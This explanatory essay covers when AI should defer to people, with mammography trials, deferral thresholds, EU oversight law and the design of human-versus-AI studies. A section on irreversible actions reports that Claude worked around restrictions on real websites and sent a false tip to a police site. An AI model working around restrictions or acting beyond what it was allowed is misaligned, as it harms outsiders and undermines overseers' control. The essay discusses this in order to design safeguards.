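Independent work now scores best with either AI, partly because neither the engineer nor the AI can be anchored by the other's list. But part of its advantage comes from the assumption that the lead analyst keeps everything the AI found. If the analyst rejected 30% of the AI's additions, as in the human-first arrangement, the scores would fall to 0.82 and 0.84, only one or two points above human-first work. That difference is small for a model with so many guesses in it.

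There is a strong case for letting the engineer go first when the AI is clearly weaker. Even if reviewers spent 70% of their effort looking for new hazards instead of 30%, AI-first work would reach only 0.72 with the weaker AI, compared with 0.81 for human-first work. With the better AI, the two arrangements do equally well. This pattern doesn't depend much on the details of the formulas, because an engineer who reviews an AI's list mainly needs to find what it missed, and a better AI misses less.

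A company whose engineers will do a full analysis anyway has little reason to show them the AI's list first. A separate AI run costs almost nothing (Lee and colleagues paid about one cent per worksheet for the cheapest model), though someone still has to merge the lists and remove the false entries. A company that wants to save engineers' time will find AI-first work more attractive, but it should compare the reviewed list with the AI's original list, because the reviewer may add very little.

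Separate lists also give a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing from both. Suppose an engineer lists 40 real hazards and the AI lists 30, with 24 on both lists. The AI found 24 of the engineer's 40, or 60%. If its 30 hazards are also 60% of the total, the total would be 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

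The estimate is too low if the engineer and the AI tend to miss the same hazards, which is likely when both learned from the same textbooks and accident reports. The estimate should therefore never be a reason to stop looking, though a high one is a good reason to continue. The method doesn't work if the engineer has seen the AI's list before starting, because the overlap no longer shows how much either would have found alone.

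## Deciding which cases need a person

A company analyses the hazards of a new system once, so an engineer can give the analysis full attention. Much other expert work consists of many similar cases, such as scans, job applications or papers to screen. With deferral, the AI decides most cases alone and passes the rest to a person. This works only if the AI passes on the cases that need one.

### The threshold

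It makes sense to refer a case when the expected cost of an AI error exceeds the expected cost of a human error plus the cost of the person's time. Let p be the AI's chance of being wrong on the case, h the person's chance of being wrong, C the cost of an error and t the cost of the person's time. Refer the case if

pC > hC + t, which is the same as p > h + t/C

Suppose an error costs 1,000, the person's time costs 20 and the person errs in 5% of cases. The threshold for referring a case to the person is then a 7% chance of AI error (0.05 + 20/1,000). If the AI has a 10% chance of error, the expected cost is 100 if the AI decides the case and 70 if the person does. At a 4% chance, the AI's expected cost is 40, so referring the case would waste 30.

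Higher stakes lower this threshold, but only to a limit. If an error costs 100,000, the threshold falls only to 5.02%, because a person who is more likely than the AI to get a case wrong makes the expected result worse whatever the stakes. If an error costs only 100, the threshold rises to 25%.

The calculation changes when some errors cost far more than others. Suppose that in cancer screening a missed cancer costs 100,000 and a false alarm costs 500, and that a radiologist misses 20% of cancers and raises a false alarm on 3% of healthy women. Having the radiologist read an image that the AI would clear then saves 80,000 on average if the woman has cancer, and costs about 35 in time and false alarms if she doesn't, so it is worthwhile when her chance of cancer is above roughly 1 in 2,300.

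An example of 1,000 cases with the original costs illustrates what deferral can gain. The AI errs on 2% of the 800 routine cases and 20% of the 200 difficult ones, while the person errs on 5% of each type.

| Who decides | Errors | Cost of errors | Cost of time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 56 | 56,000 | 0 | 56,000 |
| Person decides everything | 50 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 70,000 |
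| AI decides routine cases, person difficult ones | 26 | 26,000 | 4,000 | 30,000 |

The AI and the person are about equally accurate overall, yet dividing the cases between them halves the number of errors.

### Where the rule fails

That result depends on the person being as accurate on difficult cases as on routine ones, which is often untrue. Suppose the person still errs on 5% of all cases, but on 18% of the difficult ones and 1.75% of the routine ones. Referring the difficult cases then leads to 52 errors and a total cost of 56,000, the same as using the AI alone. The h in the formula must therefore be the person's error rate on the kind of case being referred. A model can be trained to take this into account, an idea that the review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) traces to Madras and colleagues, who called it "learning to defer".

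The rule also needs an AI whose stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is wrong in about 10% of the cases to which it gives a 10% chance of error. If the AI in the example put its chance of error on the difficult cases at 3% when it was really 20%, it would refer none of them, and the cost would go back up to 56,000. With enough past cases whose answers are known, developers can correct this by replacing each stated chance of error with the actual error rate among the cases that received it.

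The correction can go out of date when the cases change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold.

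Even a calibrated AI can give wrong answers with high confidence. Suppose it assigns a 2% chance of error to each of 1,000 cases, but the true chance is 1% for 980 of them and 51% for the other 20. The average is still 2%, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Referring those 20 cases would save 8,800, but no threshold on this score can separate them from the rest. Finding them requires another signal, such as disagreement with a different model or the judgment of a person who has information the AI lacks.

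With a threshold, these mistakes also go unnoticed, because nobody looks at the cases the AI was sure about. A person can check a random sample of them, but one person's check may not be accurate enough. An AI with a 2% error rate makes about four errors in 200 cases. A checker who errs 5% of the time would make about ten, so most of the disagreements would be the checker's mistakes. Auditing a good AI requires a better standard than one expert's opinion, such as a panel's judgment or the patient's later outcome.

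### Automating, advising or delegating

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested these choices most directly in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026). They paid members of the public to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and let them search the web. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates against known answers.

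They first showed 1,501 people the AI's probability for every statement and measured how often people were right at each level. When the probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so it was worth asking them. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed the AI. The best rule was therefore to automate the cases where the AI was confident and refer the rest to people.

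In a second experiment, new participants judged statements under several rules. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

| Who decided | Right answers | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 |
| People shown the AI's probability every time | 72.3% | 45 |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its advice | 74.7% | 16 |
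| AI if confident, otherwise people with its advice | 74.9% | 20 |

Dividing the statements between the AI and people beat either one alone and beat having people decide everything with the AI's help. Adding the AI's advice on the referred statements gained only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). This is probably because an AI refers a case when its estimate is uncertain, and a probability near 50% is little help to a person.

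When a person had to make every decision, the advice raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. A coarser signal with only three levels did just as well.

People gained less than they could have from the AI's confident answers mainly because they overrated their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would add 1.7 points of accuracy, while correcting distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. Such people need to learn how often they themselves are wrong, and telling them that the AI is good would do little. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, professional radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Even so, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz made a similar recommendation for them in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*: unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI can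 be corrected, it is best to give most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by AI.

Because GPT-4o is now old, Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. Alone, it classified 86.4% of statements correctly. The best rule would refer 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and its accuracy gain over full automation would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Each additional correct answer would take about 35 human checks, up from about 20. If people decided every statement with the newer model's advice, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

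These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. The researchers also examined 20 of the new model's apparent errors and found that 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous label, so the model's accuracy is probably higher than 86.4% and the remaining gain from referral is uncertain. The participants weren't experts, and a professional fact-checker might be right far more than 62% of the time on the doubtful statements, which would justify referring more of them.

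### How many radiologists should read a mammogram

The Swedish trial MASAI tested deferral on a much larger scale, in breast screening. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every image, although very few of the women have cancer. MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard or to screening in which AI decided whether one radiologist or two would read the images. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each woman's images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

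If about a tenth of images score 10, this takes 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports an actual reduction of 44%, from an earlier analysis.

The final results concern interval cancers, which come to light after a clear screening result and before the next one is due. They offer the kind of later outcome that an audit needs, since they don't depend on any reader's opinion of the image. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, give these figures:

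| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if its interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method passed, with the upper end just below the limit of 1.20. The confidence interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference, so AusDoc's headline about a 12% cut goes too far. The trial shows that the AI-supported method is not much worse on this measure, and it may be better.

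The share of cancers found at screening was higher with AI, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of it comes from extra detections. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while about 82 and 93 interval cancers were diagnosed in the following two years. Screening with AI therefore found about 80 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Finding the other cancers early may still have helped those women, but some might have been caught in time at the next screening or never have caused harm.

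MASAI also can't separate the effect of choosing the number of readers from the effect of marking suspicious areas. The marks probably explain much of the extra detection, since removing the second reader is unlikely to increase the number of cancers found. Because at least one radiologist read every image, the trial is good evidence that most images don't need a second reader, but it provides little evidence about whether they need a radiologist at all.

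A Spanish study called AITIC tested a strategy in which no radiologist read the images that AI classed as low risk, about two-thirds of the total (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). This reduced workload by 63.6%, according to the summary published by the Institut national du cancer (2026). The strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for standard reading, but it also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests and failed its non-inferiority test on that measure. The increases in detection and recalls both came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which produces a layered image of the breast, detection and recalls stayed about the same while workload fell by 65.5%.

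AITIC compared two ways of reading the same women's images and did not assign women at random. Its detection rate includes only cancers found at screening. The strategy's main danger is that a cancer will be missed in an image no person reads, and measuring that risk requires follow-up like MASAI's.

How much work an AI can take over depends heavily on who the patients are. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to fit AI into screening, found that systems that clear very-low-risk images without human review reduced the number of images people had to read by 20% to 70%. For chest X-rays, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports an average reduction of 42.3%, but the results varied from 15.0% to 99.8%, largely because some studies used ordinary patients and others used groups more likely to have abnormalities. A hospital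 therefore can't assume that it will save as much time as a published study reports.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work up to 2025, concludes that AI is well supported as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist. Only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, had shown higher detection, and the review recommends repeating it in another health system. England has now started such a trial, EDITH, a £10 million programme that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will expand to 30 sites, according to Xinhua's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). At least one radiologist will read every image, so EDITH will not show whether the radiologist is needed either.

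### Agents that learn when to ask

In screening, people set the threshold. *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains AI agents to decide when to ask an expert. In its system, HILA, several agents work on the same problem. In each round, an agent can endorse another agent's answer, write a new one or defer to the expert. Training rewards right answers and subtracts a small penalty for writing a new answer and a larger one for deferring. If the reward for a right answer is 1 and the penalty for deferring is c, an agent does best to defer when the expert's chance of being right is higher than its own by more than c. This is the same threshold as before, with c in place of t/C.

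HILA also uses the expert's answers as training material, so a referral can improve later work as well as settle the case. With Llama 3 8B, a small and old model, the results were:

| | Deferred, school maths | Right, school maths | Deferred, general knowledge | Right, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29% | 88.2% | 19% | 68.3% |
| After learning when to ask | 26% | 88.4% | 15% | 70.5% |
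| After also learning from the answers | 17% | 89.9% | 5% | 73.6% |

Most of the improvement came from learning from the expert's answers. The retrained model's score on the school maths problems also rose from 72.8% to 82.1% when it worked alone. A firm that stores its experts' decisions and retrains the model on them may therefore need its experts less over time, and would have to keep adjusting the threshold.

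But the "human expert" in HILA was another AI, GPT-4o-mini, which answers immediately and without the fatigue or irritation a person might feel after many questions. Results also improved when Yang and colleagues used a stronger model as the expert. The rival systems that HILA outperformed had no expert, so part of its lead comes from better outside answers. HILA shows that agents can learn to ask a stronger model less often without losing accuracy. It hasn't been tested whether they can learn to do the same with human experts, whose errors are less predictable and whose time costs far more.

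### When a machine can check the result

For some work, a machine can check the answer more reliably than any reviewer. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program confirms that each one follows from the axioms and earlier results. Nobody needs to read the proof to find out whether it is correct, regardless of how the author found it.

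In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, an open problem since 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) includes a Lean version of the proof, completed the day after the models found it. A human referee can take months to check a long proof.

The same month, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held assumption that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each. OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. A proof can establish such a result, but testing the algorithm on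 examples can't, because the claim covers formulas of every size.

With a reliable checker, an AI can be useful even if most of its attempts are wrong. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of being correct, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct proof in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Rejecting the failures with the checker takes almost no effort. A person reviewing all 500 would be slow and would probably let some wrong ones through.

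Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose a company asks for a proof that its program always returns a sorted list. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because nobody required the output to contain the same items as the input. Lean's standard library also defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a formula with a denominator that can be zero may be true for reasons its author didn't intend. Checking the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking the proof, but it requires someone who knows what the result is for, which the AI may not.

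Software tests are a weaker check because they cover only the situations someone thought to test. Suppose an AI writes a correct program 1% of the time, and every correct program passes the tests, but so do 1% of the wrong ones. Then about half of the programs that pass are wrong, and more attempts won't reduce that share.

Tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard measure of AI coding ability, uses automatic tests to grade repairs to real software. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A company that automatically discards whatever fails its tests may lose good work.

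A team can use automated tests to choose which cases a person reviews. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 changes to a program, of which 950 are right. If 90% of the wrong changes and 4% of the right ones fail the tests, an engineer reviews 83 changes instead of 1,000, and 38 of those 83 are right. Five wrong changes pass the tests and are not reviewed. Whether missing those five is acceptable depends on what the program does.

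Most of the expert work discussed so far has no automatic check. For example, no program can confirm that a hazard list is complete, or that a study belongs in a review whose criteria are still changing.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Whether a case needs a person depends on what the AI can do as well as how accurate it is. An AI's wrong diagnosis does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent that can send messages, submit forms or delete files acts on its own mistakes. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

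Fortune reported in October 2026 that the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but nobody could unsend it.

A company can deal with this risk by requiring approval for particular actions, however confident the AI is. If an agent takes 200 steps and three of them can't be undone, a person needs to approve only those three. Requiring approval for all 200 would take longer and might work less well, because people who approve harmless steps all day are likely to stop reading them. The person is also better placed than the AI to judge those three, because they know, for example, whether anyone wanted a tip sent to the police.

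An agent shouldn't decide when to ask for approval, because one that works around restrictions may also work around an instruction to ask. The software around it has to block any action that needs approval until a person agrees. Sometimes it is simpler to make the action impossible. Anthropic called the impact of the incidents minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which protects outsiders without relying on anyone to pay attention.

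### Accountability and the law

People harmed by a wrong decision want someone who can explain it, correct it and answer for it. That person needs the power to change the system, which a reviewer at the end of the process often lacks, but doesn't need to review every case. For example, the head of a screening service can be responsible for the AI's threshold, the audits and the handling of complaints without reading any images.

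European law requires human involvement in some decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives two examples: automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A company can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

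That safeguard is a form of deferral in which the affected person picks the case. It can catch confident mistakes that the AI's score would never flag, because a rejected applicant may know that the data about them is wrong. But it misses mistakes in the applicant's favor, since someone who wrongly gets a loan has no reason to complain.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and medicine. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The article generally doesn't require a person to approve each output, so a well-supervised deferral system could comply. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric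 data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

The Act became law in August 2024 and set most of these duties to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into products that already need safety approval. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so companies can't count on the original dates. It also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to make clear that a company may rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

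### Reviewers who control nothing

Requiring a human reviewer may give only the appearance of control. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The requirement can then make matters worse by reassuring the public about a faulty system and giving the organisation somebody to blame. Experiments support much of this. In the ALLIANCE trial, for instance, physicians relied too much on software that was usually wrong. Warning people about over-reliance, as Article 14 in effect does, is unlikely to fix that.

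Defenders of these rules can reply that a reviewer who approves everything doesn't satisfy them. European data protection authorities said in 2018 that human involvement under Article 22 must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Having a bank employee merely confirm the score therefore doesn't exempt the decision from Article 22.

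This is a good reply in principle, but it depends on someone checking whether the reviewer has any effect. Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it. An employer can get some evidence of this by slipping cases with known errors into the reviewer's queue. If reviewers catch 5 of 50, they probably miss most real errors too, although planted errors may be easier or harder to spot. The employer could then give them more time or fewer cases, or move them to work where they have more influence, such as hearing appeals and investigating cases the AI got wrong.

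## How to design a fair comparison

Slipping known errors into a reviewer's queue shows how many the reviewer catches, but finding out whether the work would be just as good without a reviewer takes an experiment. A suitable example task for such an experiment is extracting data from clinical trial protocols, the documents that set out how a trial will run. A protocol can be over 100 pages long, and the research coordinators at each hospital have to find out from it who may join the trial, what happens at each visit, how to store the drug and much else.

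Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, gave 13 coordinators two protocols each. The coordinators filled in an empty spreadsheet for one protocol and corrected a spreadsheet that AI had filled in for the other. They reported taking a median of 90 minutes with AI and 150 without, and they scored higher with AI.

The experiment had no AI-alone condition. However, the paper separately reports how the same AI system scored on all 23 protocols in the study, which allows a rough comparison:

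| Information | Human alone | AI alone | Human-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events | 45.5% | 78.0% | 76.3% |
| General information | 74.2% | 76.1% | 80.1% |
| Eligibility criteria | 97.0% | 77.6% | 94.3% |
| Treatments | 55.5% | 68.6% | 67.3% |
| Site requirements | 49.3% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| Visit schedule | 66.0% | 71.3% | 68.6% |
| Average | 64.6% | 69.6% | 72.8% |

Coordinators with AI scored about three points higher than the AI alone, and nearly all of that difference comes from the eligibility criteria, where coordinators did best without AI. On three of the other categories, the AI alone scored slightly higher than coordinators with AI. A hospital might therefore get better results by having people extract the criteria and leaving most of the rest to the AI. But each figure for the coordinators is based on only 5 to 11 tasks, so this is only a hypothesis. Testing it properly would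 have taken almost no extra work, because the AI's spreadsheets already existed.

### Five conditions

A fuller study would compare these arrangements:

- a coordinator without AI
- the AI alone
- the AI, then a coordinator who reviews its spreadsheet
- the AI, then a second AI pass that reviews the spreadsheet
- a coordinator, then a second coordinator who reviews the first one's work

The last two control for effort, because a second review of a long document tends to find something, whoever does it. Suppose the AI alone scores 90%, a coordinator's review raises this to 93%, and a second AI pass raises it to 92%. Without the second pass, researchers would credit the coordinator with all three points, although the AI could have gained two of them with a little more computing. Similarly, the pair of coordinators shows how much a coordinator gains from any competent helper, so that researchers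 don't credit that gain to the AI. Siddique's hazard model lacked such a control when it compared three engineers and an AI with one engineer.

An hour of a person's time can't be converted exactly into a number of AI passes. For a hospital choosing between them, cost is probably the most useful common measure. If a human review costs $40, the study could also test what the AI can do with $40 of computing, though repeated passes may soon stop finding anything new.

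The AI alone should have the same model and documents as the AI in the human-AI condition, and carefully written instructions that have been tested on other protocols. Giving the AI alone a better prompt than people use can exaggerate its lead, as in Goh and colleagues' trial, while giving it a careless one makes the human contribution look too large. When Babaeipour and colleagues gave GPT-4o whole protocols and one prompt per category, it averaged 62.6%. Their own system, which looks up the relevant passages for each item, averaged 69.6% while running mostly on the smaller GPT-4o mini.

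The comparison should also be fair to the coordinator without AI. Unassisted coordinators often left difficult fields blank, and a spreadsheet that required a reason for each blank field might have recovered some of the points they lost this way, without AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, recommends interfaces that are identical except for the AI.

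Researchers also have to decide beforehand when work on each protocol stops. Unequal limits produced Zhu and colleagues' misleading finding about the number of rounds. Here, every coordinator could have up to three hours per protocol, and the AI a fixed number of passes. The study as a whole also needs a stopping rule. If there is no real difference, researchers who test for one at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first p-value below 0.05 will still find one about 14% of the time.

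### Objections to an AI-alone condition

In medicine, researchers can run the AI silently while people make the decisions as usual, as in the British mammography study. This avoids the ethical problem of leaving a patient's diagnosis to an untested system for the sake of an experiment.

A silent run can show whether the AI's answer was right, but not what would have happened to the patient if someone had acted on it. It also doesn't work for an AI that asks questions, because the AI's questions change what it learns. Such an AI needs to be tested first on simulated patients, or in low-stakes work where someone can correct its mistakes.

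Testing the AI alone is useful even if the vendor designed the product for use with a reviewer, or if the law requires one. An employer who must keep a reviewer would still want to know if that person is making the results worse. Some object that such a test is unrealistic, and they are partly right when the product's settings assume human review, as with the sleep-scoring software. In that case, the AI alone should run with settings chosen for working alone.

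### Who counts as "human alone"

Recent studies define "human baseline" differently. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build AI agents, had two people attempt each task with a soft limit of four hours and let them use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. Its human baseline was therefore a human-AI condition. Neither the people nor the AI did consistently better. This is weak evidence that adding a person made no consistent difference, but it doesn't show whether AI has caught up with people working without it.

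*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also does not clearly separate human work from AI work. It told 424 online workers that they could search with AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI chooses research experiments, is stricter. Its 24 experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, though an AI model wrote the code for them. They were paid to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours, then had the same computing and time budgets as the AI.

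A fair comparison also depends on which people are tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. That sample suits a study of how AI compares with people in general, but a hospital deciding whether it needs its coordinators should test coordinators.

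*TasteVal* uses the best human attempt at each task as its baseline. This favours people, just as taking the better of two scores favoured the stronger partner in the pooled experiments. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for a justification whenever the human figure is neither the average nor the same measure as the AI's. Using the best attempt may be justified if an employer could identify the best person beforehand, but not if it could do so only afterwards. *AppSci-Bench* averages three successful AI attempts, which favours the AI if any failed attempts were left out.

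For the protocol study, "human alone" should probably mean a coordinator with a search function and no generative AI. If coordinators already use chatbots every day, the study could add their current practice as another condition, because that is what a new system would replace.

### Assigning people and protocols

Coordinators differ in skill and protocols differ in difficulty, so a fair comparison assigns coordinators to protocols and conditions at random. No coordinator should do the same protocol twice, since they would remember it. Babaeipour and colleagues randomised the protocols, the categories and the order of the two conditions.

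If each person works both with and without AI, differences in general skill don't affect the comparison, but what people learn in one condition can carry over to the other. A coordinator who has just seen the AI's spreadsheet may have learned where to find the storage temperature in a protocol, and so do better by hand. Having half the coordinators start without AI balances out ordinary practice, but not carry-over that is stronger in one order than the other. Researchers can check for this by comparing only the first protocol each person did. If the result clearly differs from that of the full comparison, each coordinator should work in only one condition, which requires more coordinators.

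The protocols should be a random sample of those the hospital will handle. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) used 30 cases, deliberately chosen to include some where the AI did better, some where people did better, and some where the two were about equal. This suited its purpose of testing ways to pay people for effort. But if people beat the AI on a third of the cases in a study and on 2% at work, the study will greatly exaggerate how much people improve the results.

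Coordinators in the human-alone condition may also secretly use a chatbot. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run studies of how much AI helps its users. The interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, monitoring their AI use, and letting them admit afterwards, without penalty, to having used AI. Bonuses for good work make the problem worse because they also reward cheating.

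The guidance conflicts on what to do with participants who break the rules. Some interviewees would remove them from the data. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends analysing everyone in the condition they were assigned to, with a second analysis of those who complied. This is safer, because coordinators who turn to a chatbot may be the ones who were struggling, and removing them would make the human-alone condition look better than it is. However, keeping them makes the conditions look more alike.

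### Reference answers and graders

Experts overlook things in a 100-page document, so producing the right answers is hard. Babaeipour and colleagues started from three versions of the answers, written by a human annotator, GPT-4o and Claude 3, and had GPT-5 choose among them or combine them. Human experts agreed with GPT-5 on 35 of the 40 items it was least sure about and on all 24 items in a random sample.

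The reference answers, which GPT-4o had helped to write, were more detailed than human annotation usually is. That probably lowered the scores of unassisted coordinators who recorded only the essentials. GPT-4o also graded all the spreadsheets, including those drafted by a smaller model from the same family, under instructions not to penalise correct extra information. The researchers found that its scores closely matched human ones on 35 examples, but these appear to be the same examples they had used to refine its instructions. All three researchers work for the company that makes the system.

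It is safer for two experts to write the reference answers separately before seeing any output. When an output contains something the experts left out, they check that item against the protocol without knowing who or what produced it. This keeps most of the benefit of the AI's thoroughness without making its output the standard for correctness.

The graders shouldn't know the condition either. Names and file data are easy to remove, but style is harder to hide because a coordinator uses abbreviations where an AI writes full sentences. Putting every answer into a fixed format helps. If there are too many answers for people to grade, a model from a different company can grade most of them while people grade a random share. *Principles and Guidelines* gives an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement between graders) of 0.70 as an example of a minimum.

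The coordinators will know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they work. Paskov and colleagues describe including or excluding this effect as a choice about what the study should measure. For a hospital, the effect is part of what the study should measure, because its coordinators will also know whether they have AI in their everyday work.

### What to record

The most useful record, and the easiest to collect, is a copy of the AI's spreadsheet from before the coordinator opens it and another from after the review. Together, the two copies give the repair and spoil rates. Babaeipour and colleagues had the data to calculate both rates but reported neither.

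Software should log how long the work takes, including time spent waiting for the AI and fixing its mistakes later. The coordinators in one study reported their own times, but people can misjudge this badly, as METR's programmers did when they thought AI had sped them up.

Before seeing any results, experts should also sort the fields by how much harm an error could do. Unassisted coordinators wrote a drug's name as "TPI 28" instead of "TPI 287", an error that matters far more than a missing subtitle. Severe errors are rare, so even a large study may not show precisely how often they happen. If none are found in 300 protocols, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

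To measure loss of skill, researchers would have to give AI to some hospitals for several months and not to others, then have staff at all the hospitals extract a protocol by hand. *Principles and Guidelines* lists skill loss and over-reliance among the harms to measure the same way in both groups.

### How many cases

Suppose the AI alone gets 90% of fields right, and the researchers want to be able to detect an improvement to 93%. If each condition has its own fields, the number needed per condition is

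n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With 1.96, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist is limited to 5%, and with 0.84, the chance of detecting a real one is 80% (80% power). For p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.93, the sample size is 7.85 × 0.1551 / 0.0009, or about 1,350 fields per condition. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI, which raises the number to about 2,300.

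Using the same fields in both conditions can greatly reduce the number needed, depending on how many of them come out differently. If the reviewer corrects 4% of all fields and introduces errors into 1%, about 430 fields are enough. If the reviewer corrects 6.5% and introduces errors into 3.5%, the gain is still three percentage points, but the study needs about 870 fields. Pairing helps most when comparing the AI's answers before and after review, because most answers stay the same. It helps less when comparing a coordinator with the AI, because their errors overlap less.

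### When the person is unnecessary

A study that finds no significant difference between AI with a human reviewer and AI alone may have been too small to detect one. To show that the reviewer is unnecessary, researchers need a non-inferiority test, which checks whether AI alone is worse than AI with the reviewer by no more than a margin fixed in advance.

The margin can come from the costs. If reviewing a field costs $1 and a wrong field costs $50 to put right later, review has to add at least two percentage points of accuracy (1/50) to pay for itself. With this margin, the 95% interval for the gain from review could lead to any of these conclusions:

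| Gain from review, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 2.4 to 5.0 | Review is worth its cost |
| 0.3 to 1.7 | Review helps, but too little to pay for itself |
| −0.9 to 1.1 | The AI alone is good enough |
| −1.5 to 4.5 | The study can't tell |

A paper would report both of the last two results as "no significant difference", although only one of them justifies dropping the reviewer. The second result would also justify dropping the reviewer, even though it is statistically significant.

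These tests need many cases. If both conditions have a true accuracy of 93%, a test with a two-point margin needs about 2,550 fields per condition to have an 80% chance of passing. If the same fields are used in both conditions, and review changes 5% of them from right to wrong or from wrong to right, about 980 fields are enough. Halving the margin quadruples these numbers. Severe errors need their own, much smaller margin, and one hospital would rarely have enough cases to test it.

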